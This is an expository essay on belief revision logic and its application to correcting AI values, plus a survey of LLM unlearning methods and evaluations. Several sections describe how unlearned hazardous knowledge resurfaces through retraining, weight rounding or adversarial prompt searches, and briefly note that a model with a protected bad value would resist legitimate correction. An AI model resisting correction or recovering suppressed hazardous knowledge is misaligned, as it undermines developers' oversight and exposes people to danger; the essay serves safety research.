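Now she gives up $a$, perhaps because a friend says the catalogue is unreliable. Since "$a$ or $b$" is more entrenched than $a$, she keeps $b$. She adds the most plausible world without the book, $\neg ab$, to the world she already accepted. The rain has stopped in both. If she later adds $a$ back, she rules out $\neg ab$ and regains all her original beliefs.

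This is the recovery postulate at work: she kept the conditional "if $a$ then $b$" throughout.

### Severe withdrawal and its price

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, propose a simpler rule that avoids recovery. When a reasoner gives up $p$, she should keep only the beliefs more entrenched than $p$. A belief $q$ survives if $p < q$, with no disjunction in the condition.

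Rott and Pagnucco argue that if the woman admits one world, she should admit every world at least as plausible. Ordinary contraction by $a$ violates this, because she admits $\neg ab$, which has rank 2, but still rules out $a\neg b$, which has rank 1 and which she finds more plausible. They see no good reason for this, since she had her preferences among worlds before the friend spoke, and doubting $a$ does not change them.

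Under severe withdrawal she therefore admits all three worlds up to rank 2. The only thing true in all three is that the library has the book or the rain has stopped, so she still believes only "$a$ or $b$". If she now adds $a$ back, she is left with the worlds $ab$ and $a\neg b$. She believes again that the library has the book but has no opinion about the rain.

Someone would have to tell her $b$ separately for her to believe it again, just as if she had never believed it. In terms of how hard it is to restore $b$, severe withdrawal is much closer to erasing than ordinary contraction is.

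The drawback of severe withdrawal is that it also removes unrelated beliefs. She lost her belief about the weather, which had nothing to do with the library catalogue, because she held it less firmly. Logicians call the general property expulsiveness: for any two beliefs $p$ and $q$ that are not logical truths, either giving up $p$ removes $q$ or giving up $q$ removes $p$. This follows from the ordering because one of the two, say $q$, is no more entrenched than the other, so giving up $p$ removes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them. Rott and Pagnucco accept this as "the bitter pill we have to swallow".

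They also prove that every severe withdrawal has a matching AGM contraction that leads to the same revisions. If the woman learns that the library does not have the book, she ends up in the single world $\neg ab$ with either kind of removal. An observer therefore can't tell from her reaction to contrary news which kind she uses. The observer would have to see what she believes while she is undecided about $a$, or which beliefs return when she accepts $a$ again.

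Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) study ring withdrawals, which are operations whose results lie between the two. They cite Lindström and Rabinowicz, who had argued that a reasonable contraction belongs in that range. An intermediate operation might spare some unrelated beliefs and still avoid a full recovery, but someone still has to choose how much to remove.

### Ranking functions

Entrenchment is only an ordering, and so far an ordering would have been enough for the library example. The numbers matter when beliefs change more than once. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced numerical ranks in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* because the theory of his day described what a reasoner believes after a change but not which preferences she then has. Without those preferences, the theory could not determine how she should respond to the next change.

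A ranking function $\kappa$ gives each world a whole number, with at least one world at 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true, so $\kappa(a) = 0$ and $\kappa(\neg a) = 2$ in the example. The reasoner believes $p$ when $\kappa(\neg p) > 0$, and $\kappa(\neg p)$ is the firmness of her belief. She believes $a$ with firmness 2 and $b$ with firmness 1.

Ranks also express what she believes on a condition:

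$$\kappa(q \mid p) = \kappa(p \wedge q) - \kappa(p).$$

In the example, $\kappa(\neg b \mid a) = 1$ and $\kappa(\neg b \mid \neg a) = 3 - 2 = 1$. Whether or not the library has the book, she believes equally firmly that the rain has stopped, so the two matters are independent by Spohn's definition.

To change the firmness of $p$ to $n$, she shifts the worlds where $p$ is true and the worlds where it is false as two blocks:

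$$\kappa'(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w,\\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + n & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } w. \end{cases}$$

In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn derive this rule from two assumptions. The first is that information about $p$ should not change what she believes given $p$ or given $\neg p$. The second is that the new firmness is a free parameter that depends on how good the information is.

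Suppose the woman calls the library and a hurried assistant says the book is out. She comes to believe $\neg a$ with firmness 1. The worlds without the book drop from 2 and 3 to 0 and 1, and the worlds with it rise from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. Then the assistant phones back to apologise, and she returns to believing $a$ with firmness 2.

| World | Original rank | After $\neg a$ at firmness 1 | After $a$ at firmness 2 |
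|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a\neg b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\neg ab$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\neg a\neg b$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is identical to the first. Between the calls she believed the opposite of $a$, which is a bigger change than giving $a$ up. The gap between $ab$ and $a\neg b$ stayed at 1 even while she disbelieved both, so everything she thought about the situation in which the library has the book stayed the same.

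Spohn proves that such changes are always reversible. Restoring her original state requires only the old firmness of $a$, so anyone who knew that number and could set her ranks could do it exactly. Someone who guessed the number wrong would do nearly as well. For example, setting $a$ to firmness 1 gives ranks 0, 1, 1, 2, and she again believes both $a$ and $b$, though she would give up $a$ more easily than before. If a correction to a language model works like this, its author can reverse it, and so can anyone else who can train the model.

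Setting the firmness of $a$ to 0 produces the ranks 0, 1, 0, 1, so she has no opinion about the book but still believes that the rain has stopped. AGM contraction by $a$ has the same result. In ranking theory, then, AGM contraction is a special case of reweighting, which explains why the lost beliefs come back so easily.

### Changes that cannot be undone

Reversibility depends on the gaps between ranks, which an ordering without numbers can lose. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) compares six revision operations on ranks, some of which also lose the gaps. One of them gives the same rank to every world where the new information is false, one step worse than the worst world where it is true. After the assistant's news that the book is out, this operation gives the four worlds ranks 2, 2, 0 and 1, in the order of the table.

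As after the ordinary reranking, the woman believes that the book is out and the rain has stopped. But if the assistant calls back and she returns $a$ to firmness 2, the ranks become 0, 0, 2, 3. She then believes that the library has the book but has no belief about whether the rain has stopped. The operation erased the difference in rank between $ab$ and $a\neg b$, and no later shift of the two blocks can restore it. Another operation discards the worlds that conflict with the news.

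A change of this kind can therefore look exactly like reweighting until someone tries to reverse it, which is a logical reason to judge a correction by how hard it is to undo. The flattening also shows that an irreversible change can be imprecise. It destroyed an unrelated opinion about the weather, yet she could still come to believe $a$ again after a single phone call.

*Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (Hunter, 2013) proves that plain plausibility orderings cannot guarantee reversibility. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe $\neg ab$. Ann finds the other three worlds equally implausible, while Ben finds $\neg a\neg b$ less plausible than the two worlds where $a$ is true. Under Hunter's conditions on repeated change, coming to believe $a$ leaves them with the same ordering, in which the two $a$-worlds are most plausible, followed by $\neg ab$ and then $\neg a\neg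 b$. Because they now share an ordering, no single instruction about $a$ can return each of them to their original one.

Numerical ranks keep Ann's and Ben's beliefs distinct. Ann's three implausible worlds get rank 1, and Ben's $\neg a\neg b$ gets rank 2. If both come to believe $a$ with firmness 1, Ann's $\neg a\neg b$ moves to rank 2 and Ben's to rank 3. His ranking now has an empty place at 2, which records how far apart the worlds were. Spohn had traced the problem with plain orderings to the deletion of such empty places. Hunter sums up reversibility as "What we learn, we can unlearn". This sense of "unlearn" is almost opposite to the one in machine learning, where unlearning is meant to make it difficult to return to the old state.

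Kern-Isberner and colleagues report a way to measure these ranks from behaviour. Without one, the ranks may seem arbitrary, since nobody can introspect that she disbelieves something to degree 3. If a person's responses to repeated contractions follow ranking theory, they determine her ranks up to the choice of unit, like the choice between metres and feet for a length, and two contractions in a row are enough. The procedure assumes that she follows the theory, which real people may not.

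### Repeated revision

The AGM postulates place almost no conditions on how one change should depend on earlier ones. Almeida and Casals note that this permits pathological and unstable sequences of changes. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more postulates for revision, in which the result of a revision includes the preferences that guide the next one.

- DP1: if $q$ implies $p$, then revising by $p$ and then by $q$ gives the same beliefs as revising by $q$ alone. If she learns that something is a tree and then that it is a pine tree, the earlier news makes no difference.
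- DP2: if $q$ implies $\neg p$, then revising by $p$ and then by $q$ again gives the same beliefs as revising by $q$ alone. Later news that contradicts earlier news cancels it.
- DP3: if she would believe $p$ after revising by $q$, she also believes it after revising by $p$ and then by $q$.
- DP4: if she would not reject $p$ after revising by $q$, she does not reject it after revising by $p$ and then by $q$.

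The common idea is that learning $p$ should only move the worlds where $p$ is true relative to those where it is false, as the telephone calls did. The order within each group should stay the same. Friedman and Halpern conclude more broadly that a theory should describe how to revise rankings instead of belief sets.

DP2 matters most for erasing. The woman believed $a$ and $b$, was told $\neg a$, and was then told $a$. According to DP2, she should end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had never been told $\neg a$. The flattening operation violates DP2 because it makes her lose $b$. This is a fault in an ordinary reasoner, but a developer who wants to erase a tendency would need a change that breaks the pattern DP2 describes, so that a later push towards the old tendency does not restore what used to accompany it.

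### Changing strength alone

Some operations change how firmly a reasoner holds a belief without changing which beliefs she has. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed an operation called improvement, which makes a sentence more plausible without requiring her to believe it at once. The gentlest of Camargo's operations does this by adding 1 to the rank of every world in which the new information is false, then subtracting a constant if necessary to return the lowest rank to 0.

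If the woman hears three weak hints that the library does not have the book, her ranks change as follows.

| | $ab$ | $a\neg b$ | $\neg ab$ | $\neg a\neg b$ | What she believes about the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | the library has it (firmness 2) |
| One hint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | the library has it (firmness 1) |
| Two hints | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no opinion |
| Three hints | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | the library does not have it (firmness 1) |

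After three hints, her ranks were exactly those that the assistant's call produced in one step. After one hint, she would still have given the same answer if asked whether the library had the book, but her belief was weaker, and two more hints overturned it. If dispositions in a language model behave similarly, further training could strengthen a suppressed tendency for some time before it shows in the output, and a test that only checks whether the tendency appears would miss the build-up.

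Other operations set how firmly a sentence is believed by comparing it with another sentence. John Cantwell classified these operations as raising or lowering. Eduardo Fermé and Hans Rott developed revision by comparison, in which $q$ is accepted as at least as plausible as $p$, so no numerical degree of belief has to be specified.

Raising a belief's firmness can also leave every belief in place. Suppose the woman looks out of the window and becomes as sure about the rain as she is about the book. Reranking $b$ to firmness 2 gives 0, 2, 2, 4, and she still believes $a$ and $b$. If she had learned before looking that at least one of them was false, she would have kept her belief about the book and given up the one about the weather. After looking, the worlds $a\neg b$ and $\neg ab$ are tied, so the same news leads her to conclude only that exactly one of her two beliefs was right.

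Correcting flattery by strengthening candour would be a change of this kind. The inclination to praise would stay as strong as before, so anything that later weakened candour could bring the flattery back.

### Protected beliefs

People have some beliefs that no argument will make them give up, and several theories relax the Success postulate to allow for this. In shielded contraction, a set $R$ contains the sentences that the reasoner is prepared to retract. If $p$ is in $R$, she contracts as usual, and if it is not, nothing happens:

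$$K - p = \begin{cases} K \div p & \text{if } p \in R,\\ K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

David Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs from incoming information. The reasoner accepts new information only if it is consistent with the core beliefs, and then revises only her other beliefs to fit it.

A shielded belief is a natural model for a value that developers want to protect. A language model with a shielded commitment to honesty would not abandon it because a user argued cleverly against it, or because honesty was inconvenient in a particular case. But a shielded bad value would resist legitimate correction just as well.

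The protection for core beliefs may also be weaker than it seems. *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, describes a reasoner who does not accept information she finds incredible. Her beliefs stay the same, but the information still becomes more plausible to her. If enough such information eventually counts as credible, she could lose a core belief even though each separate challenge to it had failed. A test that checks only whether she gives in would not detect the shift in plausibility until she lost the belief.

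Shields are also difficult to apply to language models, because a shield is a rule about which inputs a reasoner accepts, and a model cannot decline an update to its weights during training. In ranking terms, fine-tuning is more like someone else resetting the ranks than like an argument. A model could withstand every prompt that attacks its honesty and still lose that honesty in training. It is an empirical question whether some behaviours from pretraining nevertheless resist such training.

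The formalism allows a belief to be protected permanently. If a reasoner gives infinite rank to every world in which $p$ is false, she is certain of $p$, and no finite amount of contrary evidence changes her mind. However, the reranking rule does not apply to these worlds, because it would have to subtract infinity from infinity, so the differences between them are lost. Kern-Isberner and colleagues consider such certainty too restrictive as a general account of learning, since evidence is usually a little uncertain.

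### Repealing a rule or changing its priority

A tendency to flatter is a disposition to act, so it is more like a rule of conduct than a belief about the world. Belief revision theory grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's 1981 work on changes in legal codes. Rules can conflict in a particular case, and a judge must then set some of them aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sven Ove Hansson and Makinson (1997), who treat this choice as similar to choosing which sentences to remove in a contraction. Unlike a sentence removed in a contraction, a rule set aside in one case remains in the code.

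Suppose a writing school tells its tutors to encourage students and to be truthful about their work. The two rules conflict when a draft is bad, and the tutors, who have learned to put encouragement first, praise it anyway. The school could drop the rule about encouragement, or it could tell the tutors that truthfulness takes priority.

Repealing the encouragement rule affects every student. A tutor no longer has a reason to comfort a nervous beginner whose draft is fairly good, even though the tutor could do so truthfully. Lowering the rule's priority affects only cases where encouragement and truth conflict, so tutors stop flattering students but still comfort them. This change is also easier to reverse, because the rule remains and the tutors still have practice applying it. The school can put encouragement first again with a single announcement. After a repeal, someone would have to write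 the rule again and teach it to tutors who had never worked under it, though an old handbook would make this much quicker.

If a language model flatters because a reasonable disposition too often overrides other considerations, lowering that disposition's priority is the better correction. Erasing it would be better if the tendency were bad in every context, like a rule that tutors must sabotage their rivals' students. Lowering the priority of such a rule would leave it in force whenever nothing more important applied.

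Logicians have found that the AGM theory needs extensive changes before it can describe norms. For instance, a legislature can change a rule with effect from an earlier date, so Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2010) added an explicit representation of time. The theory also needs modifications to model changes in preference, which others do by replacing ordinary sentences with ones of the form "$p$ is at least as good as $q$" and revising those.

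Beliefs and values differ more deeply in what counts as a mistake. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective because it is false. A disposition to flatter is neither true nor false, so it must be bad for some other reason. Gärdenfors's reason for entrenching some beliefs more than others is their explanatory power, which also has no obvious equivalent for values. An ordering of values can still decide conflicts between them, and a change to that ordering can still be reversible or destroy distinctions.

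### How language models revise beliefs

*AGM-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether language models follow the theory. It gives seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems of controlled complexity, in which new information may contradict earlier information. It covers six postulates for revision and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated change.

All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically violated Inclusion, which limits how much a revision may add, and Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay as they were. Repeated revision made them worse in two opposite ways: they kept using information that a later message had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Dropping unaffected beliefs resembles expulsiveness, but severe withdrawal removes the target belief, while these models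 could damage other beliefs and still keep the retracted one.

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, did better on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. Both date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result may not describe current systems. Wilie and colleagues (2024) found a related trade-off in an older test, which gave about 30 models sequences of premises that sometimes called for a change of conclusion. Most struggled to revise when they should have, and the models that revised well often did worse when no revision was necessary.

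These experiments change the prompt but not the weights, so they show how a model reasons about stated beliefs. Research on model editing is more relevant to what happens to a belief or value that training has stored. Model editing changes a model's answer to a particular prompt, usually by updating its weights, and the aim is for related answers to change to match. For example, if an edit adds a new Beyoncé album, the model should also update how many albums it says she has released, but not where it says she was born.

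Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared edited language models with a perfectly rational reasoner. Usually nobody can say exactly what a model should believe after an edit. If it learns that an animal is a vertebrate, for instance, it should change its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but nobody knows by how much. To create a case where the right answer was known, they generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probabilities that a perfectly rational reasoner would assign after each edit.

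The edited language models consistently diverged from these probabilities. The edit changed the targeted answer but generalised poorly to other relevant facts, so the models' beliefs became inconsistent. This can't happen in ranking theory, because a shift changes the ranks of whole worlds, and the rank of every sentence depends on those. This kind of edit is therefore a poor match for reranking, even when it changes the targeted answer.

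The experiment is more than two years old and used a simple model rather than a large pretrained one. It also tested facts, and poor generalisation of an edited fact does not show that a trained change in values would generalise poorly. Still, later work has not removed the underlying worry. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found failures both in how coherently models update their beliefs and in whether they act on them. The second kind of failure matters particularly for values, because a model could describe a corrected value accurately and still not act on it.

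Hase and colleagues raise another problem that the logic does not address. A language model may express different people's beliefs in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. Correcting the Assistant persona may leave the other characters the model can simulate unchanged. Hase and colleagues also point out that developers want a model to accept any correction from a trusted source, however much it conflicts with what the model already believes, but to resist the same change when an untrustworthy user requests it. A shield that depends on the content of the belief cannot do both, because the content is the same in each case.

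### Probability and strength of belief

Hofweber and colleagues develop an account in which a language model's internal next-word probabilities determine how strongly it believes something, if it has degrees of belief at all. They hold that standards of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states that serve to match the training data, whether or not the data is true, so those states may not be beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new standard to meet, and they can then become beliefs.

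Hase and colleagues observe that a model can also express uncertainty in words, for instance by writing that something is "probably" true. These words may not match the probabilities the model assigns, and it is not clear which an editor should adjust.

Even if output probabilities measure strength of belief, they differ from ranks. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who believes everything more than 95% probable believes of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will. Her beliefs therefore violate the AGM theory's requirement that beliefs be closed under logical consequence. Ranks avoid this problem because the rank of a disjunction is the lowest rank among its parts, whereas the probabilities of separate possibilities add up. For this reason, Kern-Isberner and colleagues develop ranking theory as an independent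 account of belief, despite its many formal parallels with probability.

For correcting values, the more important difference is between how strongly a model favours an answer now and how hard it is to make the model stop, which is what entrenchment means here. Suppose two models each give a candid answer 99% of the time, but 50 training examples turn one into a flatterer and it takes 5,000 to do the same to the other. Candour is far more entrenched in the second model, even though their output probabilities are the same. The closest available measure of entrenchment in a network is therefore the amount of training it takes to change a behaviour, and answers collected before that training cannot replace this measure.

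## What unlearning algorithms do inside a network

Researchers can also examine how a correction works and what it changes inside the network. Most unlearning methods for language models are a form of fine-tuning that adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the general form:

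$$\min_\theta \ \ell_f(\theta; F) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; R).$$

As before, $F$ is the forget set and $R$ the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model stops producing the unwanted content, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ stays low as long as the model does well on everything else. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

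### Gradient ascent

A language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the answers in the training data more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. If the forget set contains "The capital of France is Paris", each step changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the probability of "Paris" fastest.

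The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that running training backwards with gradient ascent does not undo it. Gradient ascent starts from the final weights and takes a new path, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem in a simple classifier. If $p$ is the probability of the unwanted answer, the push against that answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001, so the algorithm pushes hardest against answers it has already suppressed.

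The effects of gradient ascent have been tested on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can compare the result with a model that never read those biographies. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. With larger targets, the models eventually wrote gibberish.

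### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows down as it succeeds. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a worse answer with no better one to compare:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

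Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, which stays fixed, and $\beta > 0$ is a constant. As the answer becomes unlikely, the ratio and the loss both approach zero, so making the answer even less likely barely reduces the loss.

Each NPO step is a gradient ascent step in which every example has a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

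At the start the two models are identical and $W$ is 1. Once an answer has become a thousand times less likely, $W$ is about 0.002 if $\beta = 1$ but 0.67 if $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

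When the target was 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting and preserved most of the model's usefulness. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish certain output statistics of the unlearned model from those of a model retrained without those authors. Because the test compares only outputs, two models that it cannot distinguish can still differ internally.

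### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\big\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\big\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) \big\|^2 .$$

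The vector $h_\theta(x)$ holds the activations at one chosen layer, averaged over the words of the text $x$, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ holds the original model's activations on the same text. Before training, the developer draws a random direction $u$ and picks a scale $c$ and a retain weight $\alpha$. The first term pulls the activations on every forget-set text towards the same meaningless point $c\,u$, while the second keeps the activations on other texts near their original values.

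Dang and colleagues explain that this produces wrong or nonsensical answers because the later layers receive almost the same input for every hazardous question. Those layers therefore cannot distinguish between the questions, and the model's confidence in its next word drops.

The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of four-option questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An early version, called CUT, used the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and on the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice", rather than a random direction. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A linear probe, a simple classifier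 trained on the model's activations, could not recover the hazardous answers.

This is good evidence that the activations changed, but weak evidence about what the weights still store. The method deliberately distorts the activations, so a probe that reads them may fail even if the facts survive elsewhere. CUT also updates only three neighbouring layers, so any facts stored in the other layers are still there, although the model may no longer retrieve them.

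Resistance to hostile prompts is equally hard to interpret. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU defeats gradient-based prompt searches because changing the words barely changes the activations, leaving the search without a useful signal. That would block the search without removing any knowledge. Fan and colleagues used a stronger attack of the same type and found methods like RMU generally easier to break than methods like NPO. They suggest that NPO's apparent strength may come from damage to the model's ability to write.

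### What the retain term protects

When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on TOFU, the model's usefulness rose throughout. Forgetting also improved up to a weight of about 2, but then got worse. They conjecture that a moderate retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model that had never read the biography would.

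The choice of retain set matters as much as its weight. CUT worked better with general Wikipedia articles as its retain set than with the harmless biology texts collected for that purpose, because texts too close to the forget set could reteach what the method was removing. The retain term therefore gave little direct protection to ordinary biology, the knowledge most at risk. A developer who wanted to unlearn flattery would similarly have to decide whether to include examples of deserved praise in the retain set.

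### Components that hide the knowledge

An unlearning method can lower the probability of an answer by weakening the parts of the network that support it or by building up parts that oppose it. In a hypothetical network, two neurons add 3 and 2 to the score for "Paris". Reducing both contributions to zero removes the support. Adding a third neuron that contributes −6 also stops the model from answering "Paris", but the first two neurons still add 5 to the score.

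Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested which of these happens. They unlearned facts about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from, in a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They used five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Before and after unlearning, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the unwanted answer as

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

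where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and the second factor is how fast the answer's probability changes when that activation changes. A positive $A_i$ means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it.

With most methods, opposition grew much more than support fell. This growth in opposition resembles the correction that strengthens candour without reducing the inclination to flatter. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that added this opposition "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain term, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the network that determine which words affect one another. $A_i$ estimates only the effect of small changes, so it does not locate a stored fact exactly, but a second test supported the same conclusion.

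In that test, they read from the intermediate layers whether the model favoured the correct answer or a random wrong one. A model that had lost the fact should be right about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, some layers favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time. To be wrong that consistently, the network must still carry information about which answer is correct.

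Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the loss of an existing method:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSIUU}} = \mathcal{L} + \mu \sum_{i \in I^-} \sum_{(x,y) \in F} \big\| A_i^{(t-1)} - A_i^{(t)} \big\| .$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $I^-$ is the set of neurons that currently suppress the answer, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty discourages new suppression, the method has to lower the answer's probability mostly by reducing support for it. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to gradient difference, accuracy at the intermediate layers was about chance level.

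Retraining Llama on a tenth of the forgotten facts restored its accuracy on the rest to 48.1% after unlearning with plain gradient difference, but to only 14.8% after SSIUU. For Qwen 2.5, another 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 27.8% and 4.8%. SSIUU's advantage over NPO, the best older method, was smaller, with NPO at 18.3% on Llama. On TOFU, where the score measures overlap with the original text, the same kind of retraining brought the score back to 45.4 after gradient difference and 31.8 after SSIUU, compared with 90.4 for the original model.

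The celebrity questions had three options, and the experimenters retrained and tested the unlearned model only on questions it had got wrong. Random guessing would get a third of these right. Recovery to 48.1% therefore shows that knowledge survived. Scores of 14.8% and 18.3% are below chance and don't show this, and the difference between them is little evidence of which method erased more.

Rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which developers often do to save memory, can also show that content survived unlearning. Fan and colleagues took a model that had unlearned the contents of some books through NPO and rounded its weights to 4 bits, which raised its score on questions about the books from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding adds no information about the books, so the model must have retained that information. The same rounding restored nothing in a model that had unlearned hazardous biology,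 so this weakness depends on the task.

### Forgetting France and Italy together

An unlearning method can also suppress a fact by damaging something the fact depends on. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an account of hundreds of small experiments, gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris". A network can make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting a noun after "is", and the unlearning loss rewards all three.

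When the experimenters made the model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, "The capital of Italy is Rome" weakened about 75% as much. The false sentence "The capital of Italy is Paris" did not weaken, so the model had not simply learned to avoid the word "Paris". The effect hardly reached languages written in other alphabets. The experimenters suspect that the unlearning mostly damaged the model's handling of the English word "capital" in this context. If so, the link between France and Paris might survive almost intact, and training on other capitals could undo the unlearning.

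Their solution, disruption masking, updates a weight only where the unlearning gradient has the same sign as the gradient for keeping performance on the retain set. This is meant to prevent damage rather than repair it afterwards with a retain term. Combined with a step that repeatedly restores the content so that the algorithm can unlearn it again, the method beat the best rival they tested by 40%. RMU has a similar problem, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), because it disturbs activations without regard to which features they carry, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap in those activations.

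The experimenters also tried to favour erasing over suppressing directly, for instance by allowing only updates that shrink weights, but they report that these attempts failed. SSIUU's better results do not contradict this, because it restricts the neurons' contributions to one answer instead. Still, the failed attempts suggest that forbidding one way of hiding knowledge may not be enough.

The experimenters ultimately hope to unlearn tendencies such as sycophancy and deceptiveness, which they expect to be harder than facts to separate from general abilities. A critic who replied to the report doubted that "unlearning" is the right name, because developers who can recognise bad behaviour can give it a negative reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The experimenters agreed that simple gradient ascent does much the same thing. When the model itself wrote the unwanted answer, lowering that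 answer's probability is the same update as giving it a reward of −1. Gradient ascent on a model's own flattering replies is then a familiar kind of fine-tuning, and nothing in its loss makes it more likely than ordinary reinforcement learning to erase the tendency to flatter.

### How tests can mislead

Most tests of whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues compared these with open questions, which the model answers in its own words. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and used a separate model to judge whether each response implied the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of the open questions, and the unlearned models succeeded on between 0% and 38%, depending on the method.

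On the multiple-choice test, the model scored 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, both close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the two methods looked equally successful. But on open questions, the model still answered correctly 2% of the time after NPO and 16% after RMU. Some of the 16% may be lucky guesses.

After NPO, the model had partly lost the ability to write, so its 2% does not show cleaner removal. When asked about a risk of working with viruses, it produced "@nate" over and over. Fan and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

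| Test of Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| Hazardous knowledge, open questions | 28% | 34% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 72% | 76% |
| School mathematics, written answers (GSM8K) | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 14% | 45% |

After NPO, the model could not solve a single school mathematics problem in writing, even though the two multiple-choice rows suggest that both methods removed the target knowledge and kept the rest. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate success by missing both knowledge that remains and harm to everything else.

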